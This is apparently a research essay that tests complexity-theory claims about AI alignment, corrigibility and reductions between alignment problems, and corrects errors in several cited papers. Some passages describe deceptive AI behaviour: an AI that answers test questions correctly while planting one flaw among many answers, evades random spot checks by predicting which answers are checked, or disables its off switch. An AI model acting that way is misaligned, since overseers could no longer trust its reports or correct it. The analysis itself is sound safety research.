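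The reduction from 3-SAT turns each variable into an ambiguous term, the values true and false into its two meanings, and each clause into a constraint. For example, the formula

(x or y or z) and (not-x or y or not-z)

becomes three terms with two constraints. The first constraint excludes the interpretation in which all three terms have their "false" meanings. The second excludes the one in which x and z have their "true" meanings and y has its "false" meaning. The other six interpretations correspond to the formula's six satisfying assignments, so the statement is true exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

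Young proves membership in NP briefly in the main text and again in an appendix. The statement claims that an interpretation exists, so the certificate is that interpretation, which anyone can check against each constraint. Young's general definition also seems to allow statements such as "No interpretation satisfies all my constraints". A certificate for that would have to show that a formula is unsatisfiable, so the wider problem is probably not in NP. Young has proved both membership and hardness only for statements that an interpretation exists.

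The theorem is correct for those statements, but the problem is close to 3-SAT with its variables renamed. How hard it is to check a real set of rules depends on how many ambiguous terms it has and how they interact. Both constraints in the helpfulness example link only two terms, and there is a fast method for formulas with two literals in each clause. Young similarly advises developers to write principles that overlap as little as possible, so that settling one meaning settles the next in a chain.

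Young also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an AI that answers quickly can't have fully verified its interpretation. This holds only for large, tangled sets of rules, and only if P differs from NP. Twenty ambiguous terms have about a million interpretations, which a computer can check in seconds. Young answers arguments based on typical cases by saying that attackers look for the worst cases. That is a good reason to worry about long lists of rules, but not about a list with only eight combinations of meanings, which is easy to check whatever an attacker does.

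Finding a consistent interpretation also achieves much less than finding the intended one. In the example, the five consistent interpretations disagree about the meaning of every term. Young therefore defines a further problem, which is to decide whether a consistent interpretation exists and whether all such interpretations agree on the terms that matter for safety, and conjectures that it is harder. Even an AI that had solved this problem would know only that its rules had one consistent meaning. It might still not follow them, and the rules might be bad.

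### Is a policy safe on every input?

Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying the safety of a capable AI is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if its no-answers have short certificates, as yes-answers do for problems in NP. For example, the tautology problem, which asks whether a formula is true under every assignment, is coNP-complete. An assignment that makes the formula false is a certificate for a no-answer.

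Yao describes an AI as a policy that gives an output for every input. The policy's error rate is the share of inputs that lead to unsafe outputs. The exact problem is to decide whether a policy's error rate is at most ε, where ε is smaller than about 2⁻ᵐ and the policy can compute any true-or-false function of m input bits.

To prove hardness, Yao turns a formula into a policy that reads an assignment of the formula's variables and gives a safe output if the assignment makes the formula true and an unsafe one otherwise. The policy for "x or y or z" is unsafe on one of its eight inputs, the one in which all three variables are false. The policy for a tautology is never unsafe, so anyone who could verify the safety of every policy could recognise every tautology. Membership holds because one unsafe input is enough to show that a policy fails.

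Yao says that the problem remains hard when the requirement of perfect safety is relaxed to allow a small error rate, but the two versions barely differ. With 2ᵐ equally likely inputs, a policy that fails on even one has an error rate of at least 2⁻ᵐ, so a tolerance below 2⁻ᵐ allows no errors.

In a summary for general readers, Yao says it is coNP-complete to check whether an AI makes less than one error in a million. The proof covers that threshold only if m is 19 or less. Such a policy has at most 524,288 inputs, so a computer can try them all. For larger policies, people can test random inputs, and three million without a failure would give about 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million.

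Random tests could still miss a rare failure that an attacker, or the AI itself, might look for. Yao gives this as a reason to insist on the worst case. It is a good reason to want perfect safety, but it doesn't make the theorem apply to the error rates engineers usually set.

*The Alignment Trap* is a preprint with no listed peer review, and Yao writes that computer-checked proofs are still in progress. The basic reduction from tautology is standard and looks correct, but some of the other claims need correcting. One is that verification becomes coNP-complete as soon as m passes roughly log₂ n. If n measures the size of the input, this would imply that P equals NP, because a policy just past the threshold has only a few times n possible inputs, which could all be checked in polynomial time.

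In another theorem, Yao claims that for any list of alignment techniques, some policy remains unsafe despite them all. Yao counts any procedure that turns one policy into another as a technique. That includes a procedure that replaces any policy with one that always gives the same safe output, and no policy remains unsafe after that. Yao's proof constructs a policy that is unsafe before the replacement, but not one that is still unsafe afterwards.

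The substitute policy would be useless, but it shows why checking whether a policy is safe and building a safe one are different problems. People who want a safe policy can choose a design whose safety is easy to prove, instead of picking an arbitrary policy and then verifying it. Similarly, someone can draw a graph around k unconnected vertices and know that it has an independent set of size k without searching for one.

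Yao argues that safe policies are hard to find because they are rare, but a rare policy can still be easy to find. With four input bits there are 65,536 possible true-or-false functions, and in Yao's calculation only one is perfectly safe. That function always outputs 0, so anyone can write it in one line. Yao also sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 0.372% had a hazard probability of at most 1%. That is about one in 270, so a random search would probably find one within a few hundred tries. Policies that are both safe and useful may well be much harder to find, but counting functions doesn't show how much harder.

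### Agreement between people and AIs

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to a theorem about alignment as a whole. It models alignment as N agents, some of them people and some AIs, reaching agreement on M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents begin with different information and possibly different assumptions. They tell one another what score they expect for each objective and revise their expectations as they learn.

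They have reached agreement when, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with a probability greater than 1 − δ. So ε is the disagreement people will tolerate, and δ is the chance of failure they will accept. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every possible method of communication needs at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits. "On the order of" means that the true minimum may be this expression multiplied by some fixed constant.

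With five objectives, ten agents and a tolerance of 1/1,024, the expression gives 5 × 100 × 10 = 5,000 bits, ignoring the constant and using base-2 logarithms. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Halving the tolerance adds only 500 bits. The limit applies no matter how intelligent the agents are, because it concerns how much they have to tell one another.

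But 5,000 bits is less than a page of text. The number of bits becomes a serious problem when M or N is very large. A million people with 1,000 objectives would need about 10¹⁶ bits, more than a petabyte. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should agree on a short list of values.

A stronger result holds for methods in which each bit of a message can shift the evidence by only a limited factor and the agents first establish shared assumptions in a particular way. These methods need on the order of M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where D is the smallest number of possible states for any objective and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial assumptions are. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a state, D is about 10³⁰, so these methods are impractical unless the agents almost agree at the start. The theorem doesn't rule out other kinds of methods.

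Nayebi describes this model as a best case, since agents with limited computing power or a reason to mislead one another could only do worse. That is plausible for people and AIs who are trying to agree. But the lower bound applies to full alignment only if full alignment requires this kind of agreement, and it may not. For example, a hospital AI that knows more than the doctors might correctly expect a different result from a treatment, and the doctors might later be glad it acted on its own estimate.

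Agreement isn't enough for full alignment either. The agents in the model only report what they expect, and nothing in the model determines what an AI does once they agree. The theorem gives a lower bound on the resources one task requires. It doesn't reduce that task to full alignment or full alignment to that task, so it supports neither the membership nor the hardness half of a completeness claim.

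### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi's other paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes such a short list. Instead of a single reward, the AI has five separate utility functions, ranked by importance:

1. Deference: the AI scores +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: it loses points for changing the chance that the off switch works.
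3. Truthfulness: it scores +1 if everything it tells people is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: it loses points for affecting a range of other goals, which is meant to discourage irreversible side effects.
5. Task reward: it scores points for doing its job, up to a fixed limit.

The AI maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that the safety scores always outweigh the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the task score ranges from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1, and that the weights are 41 for caution, 42 for truthfulness, 43 for switch access and 73 for deference. Acting without asking loses 146 on deference compared with waiting. The most it could gain on truthfulness, caution and the task together is 84 + 41 + 20 = 145, so the AI waits.

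The first guarantee covers a single round of the off-switch game. If the weights are far enough apart, an agent following any optimal policy waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects, and does its task as well as those limits allow. This holds whatever the agent and the human each know, and even if the human makes mistakes. An autonomous car designed this way would wait for a toddler's approval, as corrigibility requires, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned against such behavior.

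The second guarantee covers many rounds, in which the AI may also create other AIs that inherit its utilities. It allows for errors in learning the utilities and in planning, and limits the probability that the AI ever acts without approval, lies or causes an irreversible effect. But its conditions are very restrictive, which follows from the stated formulas although Nayebi does not point it out. Let γ be the discount factor, so a reward one round later counts γ times as much as a reward now. The theorem requires every safety margin to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible task reward. The smallest margin is less than the weight on caution, while the four safety weights add up to more than 4.5 times that weight. So 9γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be less than 0.1.

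An AI with such a low discount factor cares very little about anything beyond the next round. The bound also multiplies the errors in learning and planning by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term per round. For ten rounds and γ = 0.1, this sum is about 1.1 billion. Unless the AI has learned its utilities almost perfectly, the guarantee is useless beyond a few rounds.

The theorems also start from utilities that are already specified. To score truthfulness, for example, the designers need a rule for which states of the world make each message true. Finding such a rule for a capable AI is a large part of ontology identification and eliciting latent knowledge. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* treats learning the five utilities as an ordinary machine-learning problem, and suggests tests of factual accuracy for truthfulness. Those tests work on questions whose answers people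 know, so they would not distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator in ARC's vault example.

### Is corrigibility therefore easier?

Nayebi connects the two papers by arguing that the resources needed to agree on many objectives are a reason to settle on a few. The lower limit on communication falls in proportion to M, the number of objectives, so it is smaller for corrigibility, which has five utilities, than for full alignment, which might involve thousands of objectives. But a smaller lower limit doesn't show that corrigibility is easier. Showing that would take an upper limit on the resources needed for corrigibility that is below a lower limit on those needed for full alignment, in the same units.

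The agreement paper does have an upper limit. Nayebi gives an algorithm that needs at most on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages, where D is now the largest number of states for any objective. With ten agents and with ε and δ both at 0.01, the second term alone is about 10¹⁷ for five objectives. The general lower limit for 1,000 objectives is about 660,000 bits. Even allowing for unknown constants and for the difference between messages and bits, these limits are too far apart to show that agreeing on five objectives costs less than agreeing on 1,000. It surely does in most cases, but the theorems don't establish it.

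The corrigibility paper starts with the five utilities and analyses how an AI that maximises them would behave, without counting bits or messages. The other paper measures how much agents have to communicate before their expectations match. The two models therefore differ too much to support the comparison. Neither model covers how hard it is to get a trained AI to pursue a goal, which is where Yudkowsky and Harms disagree about corrigibility.

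*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves, within a single model, that corrigibility is logically independent of benefit to people, which is closer to alignment. A policy can meet the criteria for corrigibility in the one-round game but do harm on average, for instance because a careless overseer approves harmful actions, and a policy that violates the criteria can do good on average. The five utilities guarantee a benefit in the one-round game only if switching the AI off does no harm on average and the overseer is vigilant, meaning she switches it off whenever she has reason to expect its action would be worse than doing nothing.

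This supports the earlier doubt about whether a fully aligned AI would be corrigible, but it does not rule out a reduction in either direction. A vigilant overseer might use a corrigible AI to design a beneficial one, whether or not a single policy can have one property without the other.

An AI built on these utilities is also far from full alignment as people would use it. In the many-round game, every action without approval counts as a failure, so the AI would ask for permission before every step. People could never leave it in charge of their hospitals for twenty years.

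### Which problem reduces to which?

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also proves that some safety questions are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case. One such question is whether a given AI, after an attacker has modified it, could ever violate corrigibility in a given environment.

According to the abstract, the proof is "by reduction to the halting problem", and according to the body, the safety question reduces to halting. Taken literally, this reduction goes in the wrong direction, because even an easy problem like two-colouring reduces to halting.

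The mistake is only in the wording, since the proof itself reduces the halting problem to the safety question, which is the direction that shows hardness. It takes any program P and constructs an AI that runs P, commits one forbidden act if P stops, and otherwise does nothing. This AI can violate corrigibility exactly when P stops, so a program that answered the safety question would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

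The literal wording is probably also true, though the paper doesn't prove it. If the environment is a program and violations are recognisable when they happen, one can write a program that simulates the AI under every possible sequence of random events and stops at the first violation, so that it halts exactly when a violation is possible. This establishes membership in the class of problems whose yes-answers a program can eventually confirm. With both membership and hardness, the safety question would be complete for that class.

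The result isn't specific to corrigibility, because the same proof works if the forbidden act is printing the word "hello". It also applies only to checking an arbitrary AI, so people can still build one whose behaviour they can prove safe.

To get around this, the paper proposes checking only a limited number of steps. It claims that a randomised method can then decide, in polynomial time, whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. Yao's construction is a reason to doubt this claim as stated. If the environment shows the AI a random assignment, and the AI misbehaves whenever that assignment makes a given formula false, then the probability of a violation in that single step is zero exactly when the formula is a tautology. The method would therefore recognise tautologies in polynomial time, which most theorists think is impossible. Repeated trials can rule out common violations,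 but not one that occurs once in 2¹⁰⁰ runs.

### What can the human judge do?

Alignment researchers also use complexity classes to measure how much help a person can get from an AI. Evan Hubinger's forum post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) sorts proposed training methods by the hardest problems they would let a person solve. In one method, debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. If both AIs argue optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Given only one AI's answer and its evidence, the same judge can settle only problems in NP.

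The judge in these proofs can carry out any polynomial-time procedure and never makes a mistake. Nayebi notes that debate relies on a correct and unbiased human judge. A real judge might be tired or prefer the more eloquent AI. The judge also needs a rule for telling which answer is right, and nobody has such a rule for "Would people endorse what this AI will do over the next twenty years?" A method that reaches a larger complexity class gives the judge more help with precise questions, but that doesn't show it can solve alignment. The proofs also assume that the AIs play to win the debate, and getting a capable AI to pursue the goal it was trained for is itself part of full alignment.

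## What must a reduction between alignment problems specify?

Nobody who argues that oracles, corrigibility, honesty or translation are as hard as full alignment states the reduction precisely enough for others to check. A reduction between decision problems needs little more than a fast function that preserves the yes-or-no answer. A reduction between alignment problems must specify more, because AI developers build systems that cost money, are right only most of the time, and may work against them. Machine learning researchers and cryptographers deal with similar conditions, and each field has its own kind of reduction.

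*On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces* (2024) defines a reduction between learning tasks. A learning task is to find a rule that makes few errors on data from some source, such as a rule that detects spam. A reduction from task 1 to task 2 needs one map that turns data for task 1 into data for task 2, and another that turns any rule for task 2 into a rule for task 1. If a rule's error rate on the translated data is within some number α of the best possible, the error rate of the rule made from it must be within a second number β of the best possible on the original data. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, a rule whose error rate is one percentage point above the best on task 2 yields a rule at most five points above the best on task 1.

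The translated data must also come from a source that task 2 covers, because a solution to task 2 is only guaranteed to work on those sources. Similarly, someone who plans to ask a corrigible AI to design an aligned one needs assurance that it will be corrigible during that task. Engineers who have made an AI corrigible while it runs warehouses don't yet know this.

### What counts as a solution?

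If a claim doesn't specify what counts as solving X, people can switch between an easy version of X and a demanding one. A chatbot that answers every request with "I don't know" and shuts down when told to would meet the basic, passive definition in LessWrong's *Corrigibility*, but it would not help align anything. People who want to use a corrigible AI to reach full alignment need one that actively assists them and is good at research, and they can infer little about that kind from evidence that the passive kind is easy to build.

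The solver's input must also be able to express the request. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* gives this as the reason chess is not AI-complete. A starting position can hold only limited information, so it can't encode every question a person could answer. Similarly, an AI that accepts only a target temperature can't help with alignment, however corrigible it is.

Full alignment also needs a threshold for success. Suppose a method has a 90% chance of producing an AI that people would endorse after twenty years without supervision. The method solves full alignment if the required probability is 90%, but not if it is 99.9%.

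A reduction must also state the level of AI capability each problem assumes. Suppose people have solved corrigibility for AI as capable as a good human researcher, but problem A requires an aligned superintelligence. The translation then has to cover the difference in capability, which could be most of the work. In cryptography, Baecher, Brzuska and Fischlin (*Notions of Black-Box Reductions, Revisited*) separate reductions that must handle any attacker from those that must handle only attackers with realistic computing power. They point out that many impossibility proofs for reductions rely on attackers with unlimited computing power, so a reduction for realistic attackers may still be possible.

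### A finished system or a method for making one

A solution to X may be a single corrigible AI or a method for making AIs corrigible. With a method, people could build a second AI to check the first or change the goal of training, whereas with a single finished system they can only give it tasks and study it.

In one example from complexity theory, a solver's code seems to be more useful than its answers. The problem is to decide, given a formula with two groups of variables, whether some setting of the first group makes the formula true for every setting of the second. For (x or y) and (x or not-y), the answer is yes, because setting x to true makes the formula true whatever y is. *Notions of Reducibility between Cryptographic Primitives* (Reingold, Trevisan and Vadhan, 2004) points out that a polynomial-time program for SAT would make this problem easy too. The program could check whether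 any y makes the formula false for a given x. Because the program runs in polynomial time, a formula of polynomial length could describe that entire check, as in Cook's proof. Running the program again on this longer formula would show whether a suitable x exists.

This trick uses the program's code. Someone who can only send formulas to a SAT solver and read its answers has no polynomial-time reduction, unless many complexity classes that theorists believe to be distinct are the same. By analogy, corrigibility might suffice for full alignment if people know how they made their AI corrigible, but not if they can only talk to it.

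### Who does the translation, and at what cost?

People would do much of the translation in an alignment reduction, perhaps with the solver's help, whereas an algorithm does it in a learning reduction. An alignment reduction therefore has to state how much time and money the translation takes and how much capability is lost. Otherwise the extra work t in the inequality c(A) ≤ c(X) + t could be any size.

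A correct translation can be impractical to use. In *Learning Reductions that Really Work*, Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues (2015) describe a common method of sorting examples into k classes by training one yes-or-no classifier for each class. The obvious implementation copies the whole data set for each classifier, so sorting photos into 1,000 kinds of animal would take 1,000 copies. They treat computational efficiency and ease of programming as requirements of a good reduction, alongside accuracy. For alignment, lost capability may matter most. If an aligned AI needed a hundred times as much computing power as an ordinary one, many developers would probably build the ordinary one.

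A reduction must also list every other problem it assumes has been solved. Cryptographers know how easily an assumption can solve the whole problem by itself. One of their basic tools is the one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large primes seems to be. A harder goal is key agreement, in which two people who have never met settle on a secret while an eavesdropper listens to every message. Under a loose definition, any provably secure method of key agreement would count as a way of building key agreement from a one-way function, because the two people could ignore the function. Reingold and colleagues describe this as a way to "cheat".

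Some proofs work only if the reduction knows a fact about the attacker, such as how often the attacker succeeds. Baecher and colleagues note that a definition that allows such facts might also let someone supply the attacker's entire code. They expect people to notice this trick if designers state clearly what information the reduction receives.

The assumption that the overseers are wise could conceal just as much. It is modest if "wise" means that they don't want to hurt anyone, but if it means that they can tell whether any proposed AI would serve humanity well for centuries, they have already solved much of full alignment.

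### One request or many?

Computer scientists call Mount's stricter kind of reduction a many-one reduction, and the looser kind, in which an algorithm may call a library function repeatedly, a Turing reduction. A many-one reduction makes one call and must return the answer unchanged, so it can't even reverse it. For example, one can find out whether a formula is unsatisfiable by running a SAT solver on it and swapping yes and no, but this is a Turing reduction. A many-one reduction would have to turn every unsatisfiable formula into a satisfiable one and vice versa. Most theorists think no polynomial-time function can do this.

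Yudkowsky's plan to ask an oracle for the code of an aligned AI and run whatever comes back resembles a many-one reduction, because it makes only one request. A robot that keeps asking the oracle what to do next uses a Turing reduction. If the robot ran a hospital for twenty years and asked once a minute, it would make about 10.5 million requests.

Requests can also depend on earlier answers. Yampolskiy argues that a machine able to answer questions as well as people do could pass the Turing test, but only if questions can rely on information from earlier ones. For example, an examiner might ask about a poem and then ask, "Would your mother agree?" If every question had to stand alone, he says, even a machine like IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could do the task. So two claims about "question answering" can refer to problems of very different difficulty.

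Cryptographers can sometimes prove a minimum number of requests that a construction needs. Reingold and colleagues report such a limit for hash functions, which shorten messages, built from a special type of one-way function. If the construction and its proof use both the one-way function and the attacker only through their inputs and outputs, the number of requests must be at least roughly the square root of the number of bits removed. The known construction's requests grow roughly in proportion to the number of bits removed. For a message shortened by 10,000 bits, the lower limit is therefore about 100 requests and the known method makes about 10,000, ignoring constants. No comparable estimate seems to exist for the number of requests needed to get from a corrigible AI to an aligned one.

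### How errors carry over

Small errors can grow quickly in the photo sorter. Suppose it has ten classifiers, one for each kind of animal, and the cat classifier misses a cat. All ten then answer no, so the sorter has to guess and has a 90% chance of being wrong. Beygelzimer and colleagues explain that, in general, an average error rate of ε among k classifiers can give the sorter an error rate of up to (k − 1)ε. With ten classifiers, 1% can become 9%. Random tie-breaking and training the classifiers to answer yes more readily reduce this limit to about 5%. But if no classifier can get its error rate below 20%, even the reduced limit reaches 100%, so the sorter could be wrong every time.

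Perfect answers to the wrong questions can also give a poor result. Suppose a blurry photo has a 46% chance of showing a cat, a 27% chance of showing a dog and a 27% chance of showing a fox. Each animal is more likely to be absent than present, so the best answer to each yes-or-no question is no. With three noes, the sorter guesses at random and is wrong 67% of the time, although always choosing "cat" would be wrong only 54% of the time. Asking each classifier for a probability fixes this. Overseers could have the same problem if they asked an honest AI whether each of three designs was probably aligned. They could learn more by asking how likely each design was to be aligned.

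Even with this repair, small errors in the classifiers can cause large errors in the sorter. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that if the average squared error of k classifiers exceeds the best achievable by r, the sorter's error rate can exceed the best achievable by as much as √(2kr). With ten classifiers and an r of 0.01, that is 45 percentage points. Cutting the sorter's excess error to a tenth requires cutting r to a hundredth.

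A reduction may also create a question that its solver can't answer well. Suppose every cat scores 1 on some measurement, every dog 2 and every fox 3, and each classifier can only split the scale at one point. A classifier can separate cats from the others, or foxes from the others, but not dogs, because dogs are in the middle. Asking classifiers to compare two kinds of animal at a time avoids the problem. Similarly, an alignment plan might break the work into a thousand easy questions but still depend on a hard one, such as whether the finished design will still be safe in twenty years.

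When a plan needs many correct answers, the chance of at least one error grows quickly. If each of n requests independently has a chance p of a wrong answer, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance of at least one error is about 63% for 100 requests with a 1% error rate, and about the same for 1,000 requests with a 0.1% error rate, because the expected number of errors is one in both cases. A robot that asked 10.5 million questions with an error rate of one in a million would have about one chance in 37,000 of making no errors. For a 99% chance of no errors, the rate would have to be about one in a billion. Some errors might be harmless or easy to reverse, so a plan should also state which ones are fatal.

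These figures change when requests depend on each other. Suppose the error rate is 1% until the first error and 50% afterwards, because later questions build on a false answer. The chance of at least one error in 100 requests is still 63%, but the expected number of errors rises from 1 to about 19. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that errors can compound in this way when a reduction creates new problems from the solutions to earlier ones.

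Errors may also have a common cause. Suppose 1% of AIs trained in a certain way have misunderstood what people mean by "harm", and that this makes all their answers wrong. If an AI trained this way answers 100 requests, the chance of any error is only 1%, but if it makes one error, all 100 answers will be wrong. A majority vote among three AIs would cut a 1% error rate to about 0.03% if their errors were independent, but as with the reporters trained on different sensors, it doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

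The sum of the individual error rates is an upper limit on the chance of any error, even when errors depend on one another. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the agreement paper, uses this kind of limit. To keep the total chance of disagreement among N agents below δ, it allows each pair a chance of at most δ/N². With ten agents and a total of 1%, each pair may disagree at most 0.01% of the time.

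This limit assumes that the individual rates hold in actual use, but a deceptive AI can make them false. It might answer every test question correctly and save its one wrong answer for the request that matters most. If it plants one flaw among 100 answers and overseers thoroughly check 20 at random, they have a 20% chance of finding it. That chance falls to almost zero if the AI can tell which answers they will check.

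*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* comes close to stating how errors carry over in alignment, though only within its own model. In a single round, the chance that the AI acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most C times the sum of its planning error and four times the error in its learned utilities. C is smaller when the margins between the safety scores and everything else are wider. With the weights used earlier, including 73 for deference, C is about 1.1 at best. If this weighted sum of errors is 0.01, the chance of failure is at most about 1.1%. Raising the weight on deference to 83 lowers that limit to about 0.14%, if the errors don't grow with the weight.

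However, the theorem requires the error in the learned utilities to be small in every possible situation, but the abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average. An AI could have a small average error and still be badly wrong in one rare situation, perhaps the one in which it could disable its off switch. To apply the theorem, developers would have to show that no such situation exists.

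### Tracing failures back

Cryptographers want protection against every attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet. They usually prove that a new system is secure by giving a procedure that turns any attack on it into an attack on an older system. For example, the proof for an encryption scheme built from a one-way function shows how to use any method of breaking the scheme to reverse the function. The scheme is therefore secure as long as nobody can do that.

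By analogy, an alignment reduction should trace every failure of the finished AI back to a failure of the subproblem's solution. Suppose people design a hospital AI with help from a supposedly corrigible AI, and years later the hospital AI lets patients die to save money. If the supposedly corrigible AI deceived its overseers about the design, then people had not really solved corrigibility, and the failure doesn't contradict the reduction. But that AI may have answered every question honestly and been mistaken about what people value. The overseers may have asked for lower costs without considering the consequences, or the engineers may have built the design incorrectly. In these cases people had solved corrigibility and still failed at full alignment. The reduction would have to rule out each case or explicitly assume that it doesn't occur.

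Someone also has to recognise the failure. Anyone can check a codebreaker's factors by multiplying them together, but a flaw in the hospital AI might not show for twenty years. Complexity theorists have proved that a judge with limited computing power can question an unlimited but untrustworthy machine and check its answers to any problem in PSPACE. But Nayebi notes that this theorem does not carry over to a version of debate in which the computation includes calls to human judgement as a black box. Researchers have proved results for such cases by also limiting the machine's computing power, but this excludes problems whose solutions have no record short enough for a person to check.

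### From a corrigible AI to a fully aligned one

The forum post *Corrigibility scales to value alignment* defends the view that a corrigible AI will gradually become an aligned one. Together with Harms's plan for using a corrigible AI to build a separate aligned one, it supplies a good part of the specification:

| Item | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for corrigibility | The AI's overriding objective is to let its principals guide, correct and control it | Supplied |
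| Standard for full alignment | The AI approximately shares people's values | Supplied |
| Pass mark for full alignment | How close the AI's values must be, and with what probability | Missing |
| Capability of the corrigible AI | Good enough at research to solve what people could not | Assumed |
| Capability of the aligned AI | Superintelligent | Supplied |
| Form of the solution | One corrigible AI, which becomes aligned or helps build an aligned AI | Supplied |
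| Who does the translation | The principals, with the AI's help | Supplied |
| Cost in time, money and capability | No estimate | Missing |
| Number of requests | No estimate | Missing |
| Dependence between requests | Later instructions depend on earlier answers | Supplied |
| Other things solved | Principals want a good outcome and don't fight one another; the AI can do the necessary philosophy | Assumed |
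| Method of checking | Principals question the AI and look for signs of dishonesty, including inside it | Supplied |
| Reliability of the checks | No estimate | Missing |
| How failures carry over | No bound | Missing |

*Corrigibility scales to value alignment* sets aside how hard it is to make an AI corrigible. That is legitimate, because the reduction assumes corrigibility is already solved. The post also mostly sets aside conflicts between principals, which is a bigger omission. A commenter imagines rival governments, each with a superintelligence that obeys it perfectly. Neither AI is wiser or more moral than its government, so both could help fight a disastrous war while remaining corrigible. Corrigibility would be solved, but people still wouldn't have an AI whose conduct they would endorse.

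Another commenter objects to the post's standard for corrigibility. The post assumes that a corrigible AI will increasingly understand what its principal wants. The commenter says that if the definition includes this, everything follows, because achieving corrigibility then involves solving value learning. The reduction would be short, but only because X already contained much of A.

The method of checking is also weaker than it looks. Harms has asked how a preschooler could vet the plans of a corrigible adult. The post compares this to trusting an honest car mechanic who says that better wheel alignment will save fuel, since his customers don't need to follow his reasoning. But a customer can measure fuel use afterwards, while overseers have to approve an AI before they have seen twenty years of its behaviour. A commenter adds that an AI may try its best to inform its principals and fail,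 and that its mistakes will become harder to spot as its plans become more complicated.

The post also notes that principals might fall into the habit of approving everything, but leaves open how to analyse this risk. If each of 100 proposals independently has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, and the principals catch 90% of the mistakes, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10%. If they approve everything, it is about 63%.

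According to the post, people can postpone turning values into behaviour until they have better AI to help. That may be a good reason to work on corrigibility, but the postponed work is still part of t.

### What would refute a hardness claim?

If a team built a corrigible AI and full alignment was still unsolved the next day, that wouldn't refute the claim that corrigibility is as hard as full alignment, because turning a solution to the first into a solution to the second takes time. If the claim specified a method for doing this and a limit of 50 researcher-years, the team could follow the method and find out whether it worked within that limit. A failure would count against that method, though another might work within the same limit.

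Refuting every cheap method takes a lower limit on the difficulty of full alignment. The inequality c(A) ≤ c(X) + t can be rearranged as

t ≥ c(A) − c(X).

Suppose someone proved that full alignment would take at least 1,000 researcher-years from what people know today, and a team then solved corrigibility in 100. Turning that solution into full alignment would take at least another 900, so nobody could claim that corrigibility was nearly the whole problem. Nayebi's lower bounds can't support this argument because they measure communication, not researcher-years.

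The claim that every solution of X leads to A is easier to refute, since one unhelpful solution is enough. For the passive definition of corrigibility, the chatbot that only says "I don't know" is such a solution. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that a corrigible policy can do harm on average. This refutes the even simpler claim that A reduces to X with no translation at all, so that people could switch on a corrigible AI and treat it as aligned.

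The most general refutation would be a proof that no reduction of a stated kind exists. Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich gave such a proof for reductions that build key agreement from one-way functions. Their proof uses an imagined world with two extra machines. One returns random outputs that nobody can reverse, so one-way functions exist. The other instantly solves any problem in PSPACE, which is enough for an eavesdropper to break every method of key agreement. Reingold and colleagues explain that the proof covers reductions that use both the function and the attacker only through their inputs and outputs. Such a reduction would have to work in this world too, so none exists.

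Cryptographers still believe that secure key agreement is possible in the real world. The proof rules out one way of getting it from one-way functions, and Reingold and colleagues show that a proof using the attacker's code might avoid this obstacle. Baecher and colleagues therefore want anyone who proves an impossibility result to state exactly which kind of reduction it excludes, so that others can see which approaches remain possible.

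People could try a similar test on alignment by imagining a world in which a corrigible AI is honest, obeys its overseers and is a brilliant engineer, but is no better than today's philosophers at working out what people would endorse. Every entry marked "supplied" in the table could be true there. If people in that world still couldn't build a fully aligned AI, the reduction would depend on the assumption about philosophy, and its supporters would have to defend that assumption separately. Such a story can reveal which assumptions a reduction depends on, but it is not a proof, since nobody has a formal model in which to show that every method would fail.

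Researchers can also use an impossibility proof to decide where to look next. Theorists would like to show that if an NP-complete problem is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average. Reingold and colleagues report that no reduction whose questions are all fixed in advance can show this, unless many complexity classes thought to be distinct are equal. They suggest looking for reductions in which each question depends on earlier answers. Likewise, a proof that no fixed list of questions to a corrigible AI could produce an aligned one would not rule out Harms's plan, because its overseers can respond to each answer before asking the next question.
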